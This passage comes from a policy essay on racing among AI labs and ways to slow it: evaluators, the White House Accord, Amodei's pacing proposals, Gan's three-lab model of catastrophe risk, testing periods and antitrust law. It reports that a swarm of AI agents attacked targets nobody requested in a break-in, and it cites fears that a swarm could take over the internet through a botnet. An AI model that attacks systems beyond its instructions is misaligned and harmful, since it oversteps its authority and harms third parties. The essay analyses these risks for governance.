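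In the model, a firm keeps pacing as long as its rival does, so an evaluator might only need to report whether each lab was keeping to the agreed speed, not what its AI systems could do or when they would be ready. That would preserve some of the uncertainty that calms a preemption race, although news that a lab had broken the agreement could still start a rush. The labs would also have to agree on a speed and a way to measure it.

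Labs would also have to trust the evaluator. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If labs think an evaluator answers to politicians or favors a competitor, they may doubt its reports no matter how quickly it delivers them.

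## Agreements to slow down

An agreement between labs can weaken a race by reducing the advantage of releasing first, by giving labs more to lose if they release an untested system, or by binding every lab that might otherwise go first. In September 2026, the heads of several leading labs said they supported slowing down, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord may deter careless releases, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

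### What an agreement has to change

In the earlier worked example, two labs in the large market test for 4.4 months. If the first lab got 55% of the market instead of 60%, the first-mover premium would halve and both labs would test for 8.8 months. Doubling the accident cost would also lengthen testing to 8.8 months, because only the ratio of the premium to the accident cost matters.

When there are only two labs, binding one can be enough to slow both. If one lab promises not to release before month 12.1 and the other believes it, the other can keep testing until just before that date without risk of being beaten. But the lab that made the promise is then certain to release second and earns about 35.4, less than the 38.3 it would get by racing, while its rival earns 47.8. It therefore has little reason to make the promise unless the rival gives something in return. With a third lab, the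 promise achieves much less, since the other two still race each other.

### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to make models more capable at a slower rate, so that safety work could keep up. He did not propose to stop training models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

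Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, but current models show them constantly.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could verify a slowdown, but only the later steps would produce a limit that binds every competitor at once.

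The leaders of other large AI companies soon supported the call too, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. They also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. That request is more modest than a slowdown and easier to agree to. The executives' support also committed them to little, since none of them had to slow down unless the others did.

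Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an interest in preserving its lead, but it also gives up the most if its rivals agree to slow down and then cheat.

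### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. The Accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of controls:

- internal controls that track what its models can do and how well they are aligned, covering risks such as hacking and biological or chemical threats
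- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies write that they are "committed to doing this" and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The Accord includes no penalties, doesn't address how fast labs develop their models, and doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find. None of the four layers sets a release date or a minimum testing period.

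Trump called the Accord "morally binding." Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Read the deal*). Amodei signed but told reporters the Accord was only "a start," while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI announced a large set of new products the same day. The libertarian Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but thought it left questions open (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

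The Accord could still make a careless release riskier for the company. If an auditor had warned the company about a model and its board had read the warning, the company would find it much harder to tell a court or its customers that nobody knew. This depends on the auditors being good and on the warning eventually coming out.

On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31. Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Competitors will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but may not see what the auditor found.

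Amodei had meanwhile moved on to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The first three resemble the Accord, and the last two would limit speed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposal outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests the White House may resist.

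### A model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much difference a speed limit could make. The paper models three labs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research continues at a fixed rate, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

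Besides ordinary impatience, the labs have two reasons to hurry. First, they are competing for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three tie. Some lab always wins the prize, so speeding up changes who gets it but not how large it is. Second, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so when one lab speeds up, two-thirds of the expected loss falls on the other two.

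Gan combines these into a hurdle, the amount of danger that a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, because all the labs move together, nobody's odds change, and the labs weigh the whole industry's loss. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together.

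| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs race, with the prize half as sensitive to timing | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

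The common rule in the last row, which stretches 18 months to 69, comes close to stopping capability research. Labs still reach the end because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or grows roughly 2,900-fold over 69 months. Governments are much more likely to accept something like the 12-month limit, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Halving the prize's sensitivity to timing does almost as well without any rule on speed, which is a reason to take seriously the practices that reduce the first-mover premium, even though they sound less ambitious than a speed limit.

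One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the same limit.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The Accord's audits don't change what a lab gains by arriving early, so they don't slow the race. Suppose they led every lab to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, which the Accord doesn't require. Speed would then be less dangerous, so the labs would increase the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%, slightly lower than if one lab showed near-total restraint. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

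### How much depends on the assumptions

None of these numbers is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it doesn't measure how strong the contest is.

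The value of slowing down also depends on the assumption that a year of safety research at the normal rate removes about 64% of the danger from every later model. Gan fitted this figure to the AI Futures Project's judgment of how much strict safety reviews would reduce the risk. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous models, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Amodei's 2023 question about what to do with the extra time is therefore also the most important one for Gan's model.

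Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule still lowers that chance to 3.8%, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing lab's hurdle falls from 33 times that of a common rule to about 7 times.

The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule when the danger is smaller. At 75%, it explains about 65% of the gap, and at 25%, it explains 44%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the contest and the shared hazard. With a smaller danger, reducing the first-mover premium therefore closes a smaller share of the gap, and making labs pay for the harm they cause to others closes a larger share.

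If the risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push labs beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous, but they show that the model's starting point is far from the views of many researchers.

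### Minimum testing periods and staged release

A limit on research is hard to define and check. A common minimum testing period is simpler: every lab would have to wait a fixed time between finishing a model and releasing it. In the worked example, a six-month minimum lowers the expected accident cost in the large market from 19.1 to 14.7. It changes nothing in the small market, where the labs would test for 19.1 months even without the rule.

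Both labs would release on the first day the rule allowed, because after month 4.4 each would rather be first than second. A lab that finished its model a month earlier could still release it a month earlier, so some of the hurry would move from testing to training. Labs could also declare a model finished while still improving it, or divide a large change into updates too small for the rule to cover. Boeing's engineers had years to act on their test results, so a long wait doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well.

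The nearest American equivalent is the voluntary review of up to 30 days in the June 2026 executive order. Trump had planned to sign a 90-day version in late May but put it off after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A long wait would hurt each lab much less if it applied to every lab, because rivals' models would be late too.

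The order also encourages staged release, in which a lab gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure would get early access along with the government. Staged release limits the harm from faults that testers missed and gives defenders time to prepare.

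However, staging can also speed up the first stage. Suppose staging halves the expected accident cost in the worked example, but the first lab to open a limited release still wins the full premium. In the large market, the premium would then match the accident cost on the day the model is finished, so the labs would open the first stage without any testing. The expected accident cost would be 20, slightly more than the 19.1 without staging. Staging works better if labs can't win many customers until the last stage, and if they must pass certain tests before each new stage.

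Staging a model's release also doesn't stop a lab's rivals from releasing a similar model sooner. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months because it worried about misuse. Two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### Making second place worth more

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

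OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise can calm a rival that is ahead, because it would no longer have to race OpenAI. It may also make second place easier for OpenAI's own staff to accept. But OpenAI alone decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to success, and labs that distrust each other will rarely agree that a competitor qualifies. The promise could even intensify competition before it takes effect, since the lab that is clearly ahead at that point would gain OpenAI's help on top of its lead. And it concerns AGI, not ordinary product launches, so it would not have affected Google's response to ChatGPT.

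Scientific journals have tried something similar on a smaller scale. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has let researchers submit a study up to six months after a rival publishes the same finding, without counting the lack of novelty against them. A team that fears being beaten therefore has time to finish its checks. The protection is incomplete because Hill and Stein found that scooped papers receive fewer citations, and a journal can't control whom other scientists cite.

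AI labs have no editor who could offer such protection, because users and investors determine how much a lab gains from launching second. But governments could make it easier for people to switch chatbots. People who could take their stored conversations and preferences with them would have less reason to stay with the first chatbot they tried. EU data protection law already gives people a right to take some of their personal data to another service. Rules like this reduce the advantage of launching first without requiring rivals to discuss their schedules.

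Gan considers a more radical version, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No lab could then get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and each would bear the full danger it added. In the model, labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real publication would fall well short, because labs publish late, keep some findings private, and can't prevent foreign rivals from reading what they publish. When DeepSeek published R1 and much of its method, other labs learned from it without sharing their own work in return, and no lab visibly slowed down.

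### Competition law

A lab can decide on its own to test every model for six months, but it may be breaking the law if it asks a rival to do the same. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output without considering any benefits. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement on release dates could look like a limit on output, because customers would get a better product later than if the companies competed.

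Governments have acted against such agreements before. The US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them, and the carmakers settled the case in 1969. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers nearly €3 billion for colluding on prices and on when to introduce cleaner engines.

In those cases the delay made the air dirtier, while AI labs would be delaying a product to make it safer. That difference may not protect them in the United States. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

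Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Still, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, because the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards." The companies reduced their legal risk by not agreeing to limit the speed of development, but they also gave up most of what could have slowed the race.

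A law would avoid much of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Amodei seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Without a law, the legally safest course for labs that want to test for longer would be for each to publish its own policy and not negotiate release dates with the others.

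### The case against slowing down

Smaller labs also worry that regulation protects established firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were unhappy that the government worked out its unpublished review framework with the largest companies in August. A six-month wait would inconvenience Google but could bankrupt a startup with one product.

Large companies could also argue for fewer competitors by citing Gan's figures, in which the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. But a duopoly could charge more and might resist regulators more easily. A rule could lessen the problem by exempting labs whose models are well behind the frontier, as California does by applying its main duties only to the largest developers.

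Delay also harms people who would have benefited sooner. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. In Gan's model, the common rule adds more than four years to the period before AI surpasses human scientists. The model leaves out what patients and the rest of the public would lose by waiting and what they would lose in a catastrophe, so it can't show whether the rule would be worthwhile for them. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably reject a long delay, but the argument against a few extra months of testing is much weaker.

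The hardest objection to an agreement is that those outside it might not slow down. Trump has described AI as a contest with China in which there is no "second place." The two countries agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he hadn't wanted to do more because the United States was ahead. Amodei also opposes letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but argues that American labs could slow down without losing the country's lead. If he is right, an American rule could last only about as long as that lead, unless China accepted a similar rule.

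An agreement among the largest labs would not bind outsiders such as Peter Steinberger, who had no reason to ask the labs when to publish OpenClaw. The labs could agree on what outsiders may build with their models, but those rules wouldn't cover models people have already downloaded.
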